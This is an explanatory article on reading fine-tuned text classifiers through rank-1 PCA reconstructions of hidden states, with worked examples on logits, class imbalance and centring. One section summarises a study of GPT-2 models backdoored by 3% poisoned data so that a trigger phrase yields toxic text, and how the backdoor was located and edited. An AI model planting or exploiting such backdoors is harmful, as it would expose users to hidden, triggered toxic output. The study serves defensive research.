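# Rank-1 reconstructions of hidden states: reading a fine-tuned text classifier one principal component at a time

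## Fine-tuned text classifiers, hidden states and principal components

Rank-1 reconstruction is a way to examine what a neural text classifier stores about its input texts. The classifier turns each text into a hidden state, a vector of several hundred numbers, and uses that vector to pick a category. An analyst replaces each hidden state with an approximation that varies along only one direction, passes the approximations through the rest of the classifier, and checks which categories the classifier still predicts.

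The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) collects complaints about financial companies, sorted by product. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), 5,806,844 of the 6,635,408 complaints that arrived in 2025, or 88%, concerned credit reporting, while 10,266 concerned prepaid cards and 3,513 concerned payday loans. Suppose a team trains a classifier to sort complaints into these three categories from their wording alone. Its hidden states must differ in some way between a payday loan complaint and a credit reporting complaint. A single direction might distinguish all three categories, or one direction might serve the common category while the rare ones depend on others.

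### From a text to a prediction

The encoder is the part of the classifier that produces hidden states. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google (*BERT*, 2018). BERT splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 30,000) and puts a special classification token in front of them. Each token starts as a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every vector using the vectors at all the other positions, left and right. A hidden state is the vector at one position after one of these layers. The smaller of the two main BERT models has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers; the larger has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers.

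For classification, Devlin and colleagues take the final hidden state of the classification token to stand for the whole text. Call it h. The last part of the classifier, the classification head, turns h into one raw score per category. These scores are the logits, and a linear head computes them as

logits = Wh + b

where W is a matrix with one row of weights for each category and b holds one constant for each category. The logit of category c is therefore w_c·h + b_c: multiply each number in h by the matching weight in row c, add up the products, and add the constant. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Softmax keeps their order, so the category with the highest logit is the prediction. For three complaint categories and a 768-number hidden state, the whole head consists of 2,304 weights and three constants.

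The original BERT formula has no b, while *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* (2026) uses the version with b given above. Common BERT software also inserts a small extra layer, the pooler, between the final hidden state and W, so the vector in the formula is then the pooler's output.

### What fine-tuning changes

BERT first learns to fill in hidden words, with 15% of the tokens chosen for prediction, and to judge whether one sentence follows another. This training uses no complaint categories, and Devlin and colleagues warn that the classification token's vector is not yet a meaningful representation of a sentence. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples. It adjusts all the encoder's parameters together with W and b, so the encoder and the head adapt to each other. The adjustments are made to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of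 the probability that the model gives to the correct category, summed over the examples.

In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) measured how fine-tuning affects the geometry of the hidden states. They grouped the hidden states into clusters that each contain only one label and whose convex hulls do not overlap. On TREC-50, a collection of questions with 50 labels, the 12-layer BERT needed 162 clusters before fine-tuning and 51 after. The accuracy of a small separate classifier trained on the hidden states rose from 85.24% to 90.36%. On their other tasks, the clusters moved away from each other but largely kept their relative positions. Fine-tuning usually improved results, though a smaller BERT model got slightly worse on one task about the meanings of prepositions.

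*When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) also found that fine-tuning made regions of the space more uniform in label, but those regions stayed scattered over disconnected areas. The two findings come from different tools and need not conflict, since one hull can enclose several separate patches of points. But it isn't safe to assume that each class forms a single round cloud.

*Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (Uddin, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) compares full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with a linear classifier trained on the last layer of the frozen encoder. With 512 labelled training examples, the linear classifier averaged 87.21% accuracy over 11 datasets, against 93.22% for full fine-tuning. With 8,192 examples the averages were closer, at 91.32% and 94.65%. A third classifier, which uses many layers of the frozen encoder and 17 versions of each input,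 reached 93.77% with 512 examples. These 11 datasets had influenced its design, but on six others it stayed within about half a point of full fine-tuning on average. It seems that much of the information was already in the frozen encoder, spread over layers and phrasings, and that a good part of what fine-tuning does is to gather it into the one vector that the classification head uses.

### Where fine-tuned encoders are still in use

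A general language model can now choose a category from a written instruction, with no task-specific training. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) tests this on 46 test sets from published papers, using Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option in a question. Jev matched or beat the original paper's method on 12 of the 46, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method was trained on the paper's labels. With 500 training labels plus a validation set, fine-tuned encoders closed a median 59% of the gap between Jev and the published methods. Fine-tuning a language model with 27 billion parameters closed 97%.

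So an encoder is often not the most accurate option, and the main reasons to use one are its size and cost. In *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026), a fine-tuned encoder with 300 million parameters reached 61.9% accuracy on an 11-class task, about the same as a fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model (61.5%) and a prompted GPT-5.4 (61.3%). *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) put the cost of a million news-topic classifications at roughly $6 to $10 for encoders and $276 to $1,272 for prompted models. The difference has since narrowed, because those prompted models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old, and the median price that Šuppa and Kopčan paid for Jev works out at $50 per million. Encoders are also poorly suited to some tasks. In *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on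 Text Classification* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the best encoder reached 75.7% accuracy in tests of whether a statement is true, compared with 89.3% for a classifier trained on a large language model's internal states.

To alter hidden states, an analyst needs the encoder's weights and the head's W and b, which are available for a fine-tuned open encoder but generally not through a commercial interface.

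### Unequal classes and misleading accuracy

In machine learning, the categories are called classes, and in most real text collections some classes are far larger than others. Henning, Beluch and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance*, call the frequent ones majority classes and the considerably rarer ones minority classes. The imbalance ratio R is the number of examples in a majority class divided by the number in a minority class. In the 2025 complaint counts, R is 566 for credit reporting against prepaid cards and 1,653 for credit reporting against payday loans. These values are extreme. The CFPB attributes part of the volume of credit reporting complaints to duplicate and spurious submissions, and a team building a classifier would probably discard many of these complaints before training.

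Class imbalance affects training because cross-entropy is a sum over examples, most of which come from the majority class. Henning and colleagues note that classifiers trained on imbalanced data fit minority classes less well. In experiments they cite on tagging names in text, where the majority classes had thousands of examples, a model needed at least 25 examples of a class to predict it at all and about 100 to predict it with some accuracy.

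Class imbalance also affects measurement. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the model classifies correctly, and *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) gives the standard warning that if one class makes up 95% of the cases, a classifier that always predicts that class is 95% accurate, even though it never finds an example of any other class. Fine-tuning a large encoder on little data sometimes produces a model that gives the same answer for every text, and Uddin and colleagues checked their training runs for this.

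Per-class recall exposes the problem. The recall of a class is the share of its examples that the model assigns to it. Precision looks from the other side: of the texts that the model assigned to the class, it is the share that belong there. The F1 score combines the two,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, in which a class with 20 examples counts as much as one with 950. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), which compares models on software requirements, uses macro-F1 for this reason. Two common alternatives, weighted F1 and micro-F1, can still hide failure on the minority classes, because the large classes dominate them.

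In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 complaints are about credit reporting, 30 are about prepaid cards and 20 are about payday loans. Model A labels every complaint as credit reporting. Model B correctly labels 900 of the credit reporting complaints, 24 of the prepaid card complaints and 15 of the payday loan complaints. It mislabels the other 50 credit reporting complaints, 30 as prepaid cards and 20 as payday loans, and labels the other 11 complaints as credit reporting.

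| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| Recall, credit reporting | 100% | 94.7% |
| Recall, prepaid card | 0% | 80% |
| Recall, payday loan | 0% | 75% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

The useless model has the higher accuracy, but recall can mislead too. A model that answered "payday loan" to everything would have 100% recall on payday loans, and even Model B is right in only 24 of the 54 cases where it answers "prepaid card". High recall for one class therefore means little without the recall of the others.

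### Principal component analysis

The directions come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular axes along which a set of points spreads out most. Researchers often use PCA to visualize data. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used it to plot hidden states from their six datasets in two dimensions.

The procedure begins with centring. Average the hidden states of n texts to get the mean hidden state μ, and subtract μ from each of them. Without this step the leading direction might do little more than point from the origin towards the middle of the cloud. Next, choose a direction v of length one. The position of text i along v is v·(h_i − μ), and the variance of these positions over all the texts is vᵀSv, where

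S = (1/n) Σ (h_i − μ)(h_i − μ)ᵀ

is the covariance matrix. PCA looks for the v that makes this variance as large as possible. Calculus gives the condition Sv = λv, which means that v is an eigenvector of S, and the variance along v is then the eigenvalue λ. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component, v_1. The second, v_2, has the largest variance among all directions perpendicular to v_1, and the process continues until there are as many components as numbers in the hidden state.

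The component score z_k = v_k·(h − μ) is the position of one text along component k. The explained variance of component k is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, usually given as a percentage.

A case with two numbers per hidden state fits on graph paper. Let four texts have the hidden states (25, 20), (31, 12), (9, 8) and (15, 0). Their mean is (20, 10), and they form the corners of a tilted rectangle, 20 units long and 10 wide. The first component runs parallel to the long side, v_1 = (0.8, 0.6), and the second parallel to the short side, v_2 = (−0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the mean from the first text leaves (5, 10), so its scores are

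z_1 = 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 10

z_2 = −0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 5

Each of the four texts scores 10 or −10 on the first component and 5 or −5 on the second. The variances are 100 and 25, so the components explain 80% and 20% of the total. Someone who knows only z_1 can tell which end of the rectangle a text is at, but not which of the two corners at that end.

Rescaling the coordinates before PCA can change the components. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) applied PCA to an image classifier after rescaling every coordinate to a standard deviation of one. In the rectangle example, this would turn the first component to (0.71, 0.71) in the rescaled coordinates and lower its share of the variance to 79%. The effect can be much larger with hundreds of coordinates whose spreads differ widely. They fitted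 the rescaling and the components on training data and applied both unchanged to the test data, so the test examples didn't influence the axes. The sign of a component is arbitrary, since v_k and −v_k describe the same axis.

PCA doesn't use the class labels or the head's weights. An explained variance of 80% therefore measures how much of the hidden states' spread lies along a direction, not whether the classifier uses that spread to tell payday loans from prepaid cards. PCA by itself discards nothing, because μ plus all the terms z_k v_k gives back h exactly. A rank-1 reconstruction keeps only μ and one of those terms.

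## Rebuilding a hidden state from one component

The keep-only test replaces every hidden state with its rank-1 reconstruction and counts what the classifier still gets right. It has six steps.

1. Run the fine-tuned classifier on its training texts and save the hidden state h of each text at one chosen point in the model. Switch off dropout, the random zeroing of numbers during training.
2. Fit PCA to the saved hidden states. This gives the mean hidden state μ and the components v_1, v_2 and so on.
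3. Run the classifier on held-out texts, save their hidden states at the same point, and compute the component score z_k = v_k·(h − μ) for each text. Both μ and v_k come from step 2.
4. Form the reconstruction μ + z_k v_k.
5. Put the reconstruction in place of h and run the rest of the model with all its weights unchanged.
6. Take the class with the highest logit as the prediction, and tabulate the predictions by true class.

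Each row of the table gives the recall for one true class. If the full model correctly labels 15 of 20 payday loan complaints and component 3 alone correctly labels 12 of the 20, recall falls from 75% to 60%. This figure should be compared with the other rows and with the prediction from μ alone, which is the same for every text. A second table, whose rows are the full model's predictions, shows how often the component reproduces those predictions, including the mistakes.

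In the rectangle example, the text at (25, 20) has z_1 = 10, so its reconstruction is (20, 10) + 10 × (0.8, 0.6) = (28, 16). The text at (31, 12) also has z_1 = 10 and therefore has the same reconstruction, while (9, 8) and (15, 0) are both reconstructed as (12, 4). The rest of the model gives both texts in a pair the same answer, so if they belong to different classes, at least one answer is wrong. The second component pairs the texts differently: (25, 20) and (9, 8) move to (17, 14), and (31, 12) and (15, 0) move to (23, 6).

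The average squared distance between a hidden state and its reconstruction equals the sum of the eigenvalues of the discarded components. In the rectangle, this is 25 when we keep only the first component and 100 when we keep only the second. No other single direction gives a closer reconstruction than v_1, but a close reconstruction can still lead to a different prediction.

An analyst who rescaled the coordinates before PCA has to undo the rescaling before step 5. The arbitrary sign of v_k doesn't affect the result, because flipping it also flips z_k and leaves their product unchanged. Numerical precision can affect the result. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) developed *SliceGPT*, a method for shrinking language models with PCA, and switched to double precision after finding that computing the components in single precision changed the final accuracy.

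The number of classes is a reasonable first guess at how many components to run. Matton and de Oliveira (2019), in *Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models*, compared the share of variance that each component explains in BERT's classification-token vectors before and after fine-tuning. On film reviews with two classes, only the first component's share grew. On news with four classes, the shares of the first four grew, and on encyclopedia entries with 14 classes, the shares of the first 13 grew or held steady. The classes in these datasets are equal in size, though, so it is safer to run more components when the data is imbalanced.

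### With and without the mean

Many programs compute PCA through singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the matrix X, with one hidden state per row, as a sum of simple matrices, each with its own direction. If the analyst has subtracted μ from every row, these directions are the principal components. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, point out that this step is easy to skip by accident because covariance functions usually subtract the mean automatically but SVD functions do not. Using four measurements from each of 150 iris flowers, they found that the plots with and without centering looked similar, but most of the points had moved.

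Without centring, the directions are the eigenvectors of a different matrix. As Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, sets out, it is related to the covariance matrix S by

(1/n) Σ h_i h_iᵀ = S + μμᵀ

If the mean is large compared with the spread, the term μμᵀ dominates and the first uncentred direction, u_1, lies close to μ. In the rectangle, the average squared length of the hidden states is 625, with 500 from the mean and 125 from the variance. The direction u_1 is (0.88, 0.47), about 1° from the mean and 9° from v_1. It captures 96% of the 625, but most of that comes from the mean, so the figure isn't comparable with the 80% of variance that v_1 explains.

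Kim and You give a condition under which u_1 must be close to μ. In terms of variances, it amounts to

sin²θ ≤ (λ_1 − λ_d) / ‖μ‖²

where θ is the angle between u_1 and μ, λ_1 and λ_d are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of S, and ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean. For the rectangle the right-hand side is 75/500, which allows an angle of up to 23°. Kim and You suggest that the condition becomes easier to meet as the number of texts grows. But the singular values in their formula grow with the number of texts too, so the two effects cancel and only the size of the mean relative to the spread matters.

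A common rule of thumb is that the second uncentred component matches the first centred one, the third matches the second, and so on. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) states this rule for the case where u_1 points exactly along the mean μ, and reports that in practice it nearly does. The rule also requires the hidden states to vary little along μ. Kim and You prove that if v_1 is parallel to μ, meaning the states vary most in that direction, the two sets of components are identical. The rectangle is close to this case. Its u_2 is 9° from v_2 and 81° from v_1, so an analyst who took u_2 for the first principal component would mistake the rectangle's second direction of variation for its first.

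The uncentred version reconstructs a hidden state as (u_k·h)u_k, without adding back the mean. For k = 2, it sends the text at (25, 20) to about (−2.8, 5.3), far from all four original texts, whereas the centred version sends it to (17, 14). A classifier's response to a vector so unlike its usual hidden states is weak evidence of what it does with real texts. The centred version is therefore the better choice for any component after the first, and from here on "rank-1 reconstruction" means the centred version.

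Strictly speaking, the name fits only part of the formula. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its rows span, counted from the origin. With one reconstruction per row, the matrix is

1μᵀ + z v_kᵀ

where 1 is a column of ones and z is the column of component scores. Each term has rank 1, and the sum generally has rank 2. In the rectangle, (28, 16) and (12, 4) are not multiples of each other, so the rank is indeed 2. The reconstructions still lie on one straight line, but this line passes through μ and usually misses the origin. The rank drops to 1 if μ is zero or parallel to v_k.

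### Where the reconstruction enters the model

The simplest place to apply the reconstruction is directly before a linear head. Each logit is then a straight-line function of z_k, so the analyst can work out the predictions by hand.

In many BERT classifiers, a pooler comes before the linear head. It multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix, adds constants and applies tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. RoBERTa's standard classification head contains a similar dense-and-tanh layer before its last linear layer. If the reconstruction is fed in before this layer, each coordinate of the output has the form tanh(p + z_k q), where p comes from the mean and q from the component. The coordinates level off at different scores, so the straight line of reconstructions becomes a curve. A logit can then rise and fall as z_k increases, which is impossible with a linear head alone. For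 example, tanh(z + 2) − tanh(z − 2) is 1.93 at z = 0 but only 0.04 at z = 4 or z = −4.

Fitting PCA to the output of the tanh layer avoids the curve. But the components then describe different vectors, so "component 1" after the layer may not match "component 1" before it. Some reconstructions may also contain values outside the range −1 to 1, which tanh never produces. Either place is valid, but a result is hard to interpret unless the analyst states where PCA was fitted.

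Rebuilding a hidden state at an earlier layer raises further problems because later layers combine information from all positions. If the analyst rebuilds only the classification token, the next layer can copy the missing information back from the full hidden states of the other tokens. A fair test has to rebuild every token, which means fitting PCA to tokens rather than to whole texts. The leading component may then describe a difference between kinds of token, such as punctuation and ordinary words, that has no connection to the classes.

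The second problem is layer normalisation, which BERT applies after each block has added its update to the hidden state. Ashkboos and colleagues describe the operation, which for a single vector x is

LayerNorm(x) = α ⊙ (x − x̄)/s + β

Here x̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the numbers inside that one vector, α and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplication number by number. The average x̄ is a single number, unlike μ, which is an average over texts. Dividing by s gives every vector the same length before α and β act on it, so a large component score loses much of its effect. Suppose that, after subtracting x̄, the mean part has length 10, the component has length 1, and the two are perpendicular. If we ignore the block's own update, a component with score z contributes z/√(100 + z²) to a vector scaled to length one. The contribution is 0.71 for a score of 10, 0.89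 for 20 and 0.97 for 40, so doubling the score from 20 to 40 hardly changes what the next layer receives.

Components also change from layer to layer. Ashkboos and colleagues first planned to use one set of directions for a whole language model, but found that the signals at different blocks were not aligned, so they computed a separate set for each block. An analyst comparing layers must therefore repeat step 2 at each one.

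### Keeping several components

The keep-only test belongs to a family of methods that simplify part of a model and observe the effect.

| Method | What the analyst changes | What the analyst trains or tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-only test | h becomes μ + z_k v_k | nothing |
| Top-k reconstruction | h becomes μ + z_1 v_1 + … + z_k v_k | nothing |
| Removal test | h becomes h − z_k v_k | nothing |
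| Probe on one score | a new classifier replaces the rest of the model | the new classifier |
| Low-rank weights | a simpler matrix replaces a weight matrix | nothing, or a few scaling factors |

The most common related method keeps the first k components instead of only one. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, used it on networks that predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as the energy that binds a nucleus together, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. They kept a layer's scores on the first k principal components, set the rest to zero, mapped the result back to the original space, and ran it through the rest of the network. They repeated this for increasing k at several layers and recovered most of the network's performance with relatively few components.

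Such a curve shows what each component adds to the ones before it, but not what it does alone. In the same paper, Kitouni and colleagues also used a procedure closer to the keep-only test. They varied two component scores over a grid, held all the other components at their means, and recorded the network's output at every point. With the neutron number fixed at 100, predicted binding energy changed steadily along the first component, in line with the rule that larger nuclei have more binding energy. The keep-only test is the one-dimensional case of this map, except that it uses the scores of real texts instead of a grid.

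They also compared components of the last layer before the output with terms from nuclear theory. The first resembled the term for the size of the nucleus. The seventh varied on a much smaller scale and resembled a correction that depends on whether the numbers of protons and neutrons are even or odd. The comparison used the similarity of patterns across nuclei, so it shows what the scores correlate with, but not how well the network would predict from each component alone.

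The closest published match to a keep-only test on text appears to be an experiment by Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*. They gave the language model Llama2-70B a prompt with eight labelled examples followed by a text to classify, and took the hidden state of the last token. They centred these hidden states, kept the ten leading directions, added the mean back, and fed the result directly into the output layer. Accuracy rose by more than 10% in some middle layers. Part of this gain may come from suppressing words that aren't labels, since the model can output any word in its vocabulary, whereas a fine-tuned head with three outputs can only produce labels.

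Yang and colleagues then reduced the number of directions to five, two and one. With one direction, the model sometimes kept or even improved its accuracy on two-class tasks. Using one or two directions could lower accuracy in the later layers on three-class tasks, and lowered it at every layer on TREC, a set of questions with six classes. This is consistent with more classes needing more directions. But they never tested the second or third direction alone, and they reported only overall accuracy, so we can't tell which of the six question types the model could still classify. They also used a prompted model with a general-purpose language output layer, rather than a classifier whose hidden states and small head had been fitted to each other by fine-tuning.

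*How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?*, a theoretical study from 2024, reports a similar result for images. A network represented each face photograph by 256 numbers, and reconstructions from the five leading directions came within 4.5% of the full accuracy on a two-class task. Mehta and Bonner (2026) used reconstruction for a different purpose in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*. They rebuilt image representations from the top k components and compared them with brain recordings, which tests how the representations are arranged and involves no predictions.

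### Removing a component or training a probe

A removal test subtracts z_k v_k from h. In two dimensions, removing one component is the same as keeping the other. In a 768-number hidden state, removal leaves 767 components, and the model may still get the same information from them, so removal and rank-1 reconstruction can give different results for the same component.

A probe is a new classifier trained on all or part of the hidden states. Matton and de Oliveira trained linear probes on five principal components of fine-tuned BERT's classification-token vector. On their three datasets, accuracy was at most 1.05 percentage points below that of probes on all the components. They also trained probes on single raw coordinates, choosing the best coordinate for each dataset. On the two-class film reviews, one coordinate gave 93.7% accuracy, as good as all 768. On the four-class news, one coordinate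 gave 83.6% and all 768 gave 94.7%. The gap was larger on the 14-class encyclopedia entries, where one coordinate gave 60.9% and all 768 gave 99.3%.

These results show that the component contains the information, but the original head may not use it as the probe does. Suppose that texts of class A have scores near 1 on some component and texts of class B have scores near −1. A probe with its boundary at zero can separate them perfectly. But if the original head's logit for A exceeds its logit for B by 5 + z, where z is the score, the head predicts A for every reconstruction. Recall for B would then be 0% in the keep-only test and 100% with the probe.

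A raw coordinate is one of the 768 numbers, whereas a principal component is usually a weighted mixture of all of them. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) runs fine-tuned BERT models on only two or three coordinates. There are 294,528 possible pairs, so the experiments sampled between 1% and 5% of them, depending on the dataset. On a test of grammatical acceptability, the sentences that the full model got right but models using the five best sets of coordinates consistently got wrong were grammatical ones mislabelled as ungrammatical.

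### Simplifying weights instead of hidden states

SVD can also simplify a model's weights. *The Truth is in There* (2023) replaces individual weight matrices in a language model with low-rank versions that keep only the largest singular values. For a given rank, this is the closest approximation to the original matrix. The decomposition needs no texts, so its directions describe what a layer can do to any input. Principal components of hidden states depend on the texts the analyst ran, so a different mix of complaints would produce different components.

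Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, combined the two approaches. They studied GPT-2 models with a backdoor: after training on data of which 3% was poisoned, the models were much more likely to produce toxic text when a trigger phrase appeared. Other tests had pointed to the feed-forward modules in the early layers, the parts that process each position separately. To check this result and to edit the backdoor, they developed principal component projection ablation, which replaces a whole module of the network with a single low-rank matrix. They collected the module's outputs, subtracted the mean, ran PCA, and kept r components a_1, …, a_r. In place of the module, the model then computes

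f(h) = Σ σ_i (a_i·h) a_i

where h is the module's input and the sum runs over the r components. The numbers σ_i are scaling factors, which Lamparth and Reuel tuned until the model's behaviour matched the original.

Even with r = 1, this isn't a rank-1 reconstruction. The formula applies components computed from the module's outputs to the module's input, and it never adds the mean output back. The model also keeps the rest of the hidden state, because it adds the module's output to h instead of replacing h with it. A successful replacement therefore shows that a simple operation can replace one module, but the model may still need more than one direction of the hidden state.

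In a toy model with two kinds of words, positive and negative, a rank-1 replacement for the first layer's feed-forward module reproduced the backdoor. After a positive word and the trigger, 35% of the ten most likely next words were negative, the same share as in the original model. But the model's general prediction loss rose from 5.46 to 6.25. The same replacement in the third layer left the loss unchanged. The method worked less well in a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Fixing two feed-forward modules at their average outputs cut the backdoor's success rate from 0.29 to 0.12, and rank-2 replacements raised it only to 0.19. With different scaling factors, the same components lowered it to 0.07.

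As a check, Lamparth and Reuel replaced an attention module in a toy model in the same way and found that changing the scaling factors barely affected the backdoor, so the result isn't purely a product of tuning. Still, a match with the original model is weaker evidence when someone has adjusted the replacement to produce it. The keep-only test has no scaling factors to adjust. The analyst chooses the texts, the insertion point and the component, and these choices determine the predictions.

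## What the head can predict from one component

When a rank-1 reconstruction goes directly into a linear head, an analyst can work out which classes a component can predict before running any texts. These results don't carry over to nonlinear heads, which turn the straight lines described here into curves.

### One straight line per class

If μ + z_k v_k replaces h, the logit of class c becomes

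w_c·(μ + z_k v_k) + b_c = (w_c·μ + b_c) + z_k (w_c·v_k)

The first bracket is the same for every text. It is the mean logit of class c, the score that the head gives to the mean hidden state. Call it a_c. The product w_c·v_k is also a fixed number, the slope s_c. Therefore

logit of class c = a_c + z_k s_c

Each class's logit, plotted against z_k, is a straight line with intercept a_c and slope s_c. The head predicts the class whose line is highest at the text's value of z_k.

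In the rectangle example, μ is (20, 10) and v_1 is (0.8, 0.6). Suppose a class has weights (0.5, 1) and constant −18. Its mean logit is 0.5 × 20 + 1 × 10 − 18 = 2, and its slope on the first component is 0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 1. The text at (25, 20) has z_1 = 10, so its logit from the first component alone is 2 + 1 × 10 = 12. The class's slope on the second component is 0.5 and the text's score is 5, so that component adds 2.5, which gives the full model's logit of 14.5.

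If the logit lines for classes c and j have different slopes, they cross exactly once, at z = (a_j − a_c)/(s_c − s_j), and class c has the higher logit on only one side of this point. The head predicts c only where c has a higher logit than every other class. This region is the overlap of several half-lines, so it is a single interval, which may be empty. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, describe the same geometry in any number of dimensions, where each comparison between two classes cuts the space in half and the head predicts a class only where all of its halves overlap.

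A class therefore wins on at most one interval of scores. As the score rises, each new winner has a steeper slope than the last, because a line can only overtake another by being steeper. The class with the lowest slope wins at the far left and the class with the highest slope at the far right. A class in between wins somewhere only if

a_c > [(s_hi − s_c) a_lo + (s_c − s_lo) a_hi] / (s_hi − s_lo)

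for every class "lo" with a lower slope and every class "hi" with a higher one. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two classes' mean logits, with more weight on the class whose slope is closer to s_c. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved a related result for language models whose output layer has no constants. If a word's weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the other words' vectors (the smallest convex shape that contains them), the model can never rank that word first.

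The straight-line equation also appears in statistics. *Bayesian Dimensionality Assessment for the Multidimensional Nominal Response Model* (Revuelta and Ximénez, 2017) describes Bock's model of questionnaire answers, in which each possible answer has an intercept and a slope on a hidden trait. The intercept is the answer's value for a person at the population mean, just as a_c is the logit at the mean hidden state. *A Multinomial Canonical Decomposition Model* (de Rooij, 2024) discusses a similar 1984 model by Anderson, which limits the slopes of a regression with several outcomes to rank 1. Statisticians fit the slopes and intercepts of these models so that one dimension describes the answers as well as possible. In the keep-only test, the slopes and intercepts come from a head that learned to use all the dimensions together, so there is less reason to expect good predictions from one.

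### The role of the mean logits

If a text's score is near zero, its logits are close to the mean logits, and the head predicts the class with the highest mean logit. With imbalanced data this is often the majority class. Because the head is linear, a_c equals the average of class c's logit over all the texts used for PCA, and most of those texts belong to the majority class.

Suppose a two-class model puts the majority class's logit 4 above the minority class's on majority texts, on average, and 4 below it on minority texts. If 95% of the texts belong to the majority class, the gap between the mean logits is

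0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 4 = 3.6

A component has to shift this gap by more than 3.6 before the head can predict the minority class. More generally, in a two-class model, the minority class has the higher mean logit only if its average lead on its own texts is more than R times the majority class's average lead on its own texts, where R is the imbalance ratio.

The gap would be zero if the analyst had fitted PCA to equal numbers of texts from each class, even with the same classifier. A keep-only result therefore applies to a particular mix of texts, and an analyst should state that mix and report the mean logits.

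*Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) cites earlier findings that prompted language models also often give certain labels higher logits, even when the text to classify is blank or meaningless.

### A worked example with three classes

This example uses a classifier with a common class, A, and two others, B and C. Its hidden states vary along only two components, which keeps the arithmetic short.

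| Class | Mean logit | Slope on component 1 | Slope on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −0.8 | 2.5 |

On component 1, the logits of A, B and C are 2 + z, 0.5 − z and −0.8z. The lines for A and B cross at z = −0.75, so B wins below that score and A wins above it. C beats A only below −1.11 and B only above 2.5, so it never wins. C comes closest at −0.75, where its logit is 0.6 and the other two are 1.25. If its mean logit were a little above 0.65 instead of 0, C would win on a narrow interval around that score.

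On component 2, the logits for A, B and C are 2, 0.5 − z and 2.5z. B wins below −1.5, A wins from −1.5 to 0.8, and C wins above 0.8. All three classes can win here, but each needs texts with scores in its interval. Grivas and colleagues similarly note that, for heads with constants, a class's winning region may lie outside the range of vectors that the encoder produces. If the scores on component 2 had a standard deviation of 0.3, C's interval would begin 2.7 standard deviations from the mean, so few texts would reach it despite C's steep slope.

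Now take a text whose score is −1 on component 1 and 0.6 on component 2.

| Input to the head | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean hidden state | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | A |
| Component 1 only | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | B |
| Component 2 only | 2.0 | −0.1 | 1.5 | A |
| Full hidden state | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.3 | C |

For this text, the full model correctly predicts C by a clear margin, but component 1 alone predicts B and component 2 alone predicts A. Counting predicted labels would therefore not show that either component contributed to the correct answer.

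The result for component 2 depends on the mean. If the analyst feeds in z_k v_k without adding μ, and the head's constants are all zero, the logits from component 2 are 0, −0.6 and 1.5, and the prediction is C. This looks like an improvement, but the head can now predict at most two classes from any one component, however many classes there are. Every line passes through zero, so the class with the highest slope is predicted at every positive score and the class with the lowest slope at every negative score. On component 2, A would never be predicted, although it is the most common class.

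### Logits add up, predictions do not

Because μ and the terms for all the components add up to h, the full logit from a linear head is also a sum:

logit of class c = a_c + z_1 s_c1 + z_2 s_c2 + …

where s_ck is the slope of class c on component k. *DePass* (2025) applies the same identity to other ways of dividing up the final hidden state, for example by the input token that each part came from. The identity also provides a check on the analyst's code. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that grade answers, adds up all the contributions and the constant and tests whether the total matches the model's own output to floating-point precision. In a keep-only test, this check would expose a missing mean or a rescaling that the analyst forgot to undo.

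The prediction is the position of the largest logit. Positions can't be added, but the margin between two classes, which is the difference between their logits, can be. C's margins for the example text break down as follows.

| Margin | From the mean | From component 1 | From component 2 | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | −2.0 | +1.8 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| C over B | −0.5 | −0.2 | +2.1 | +1.4 |

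The head can never predict C from component 1 alone, but component 1 contributes more than component 2 to C's lead over A. Without component 1, the head would classify the text as A. Component 2 puts C ahead of B, so the full model needs both components to predict C.

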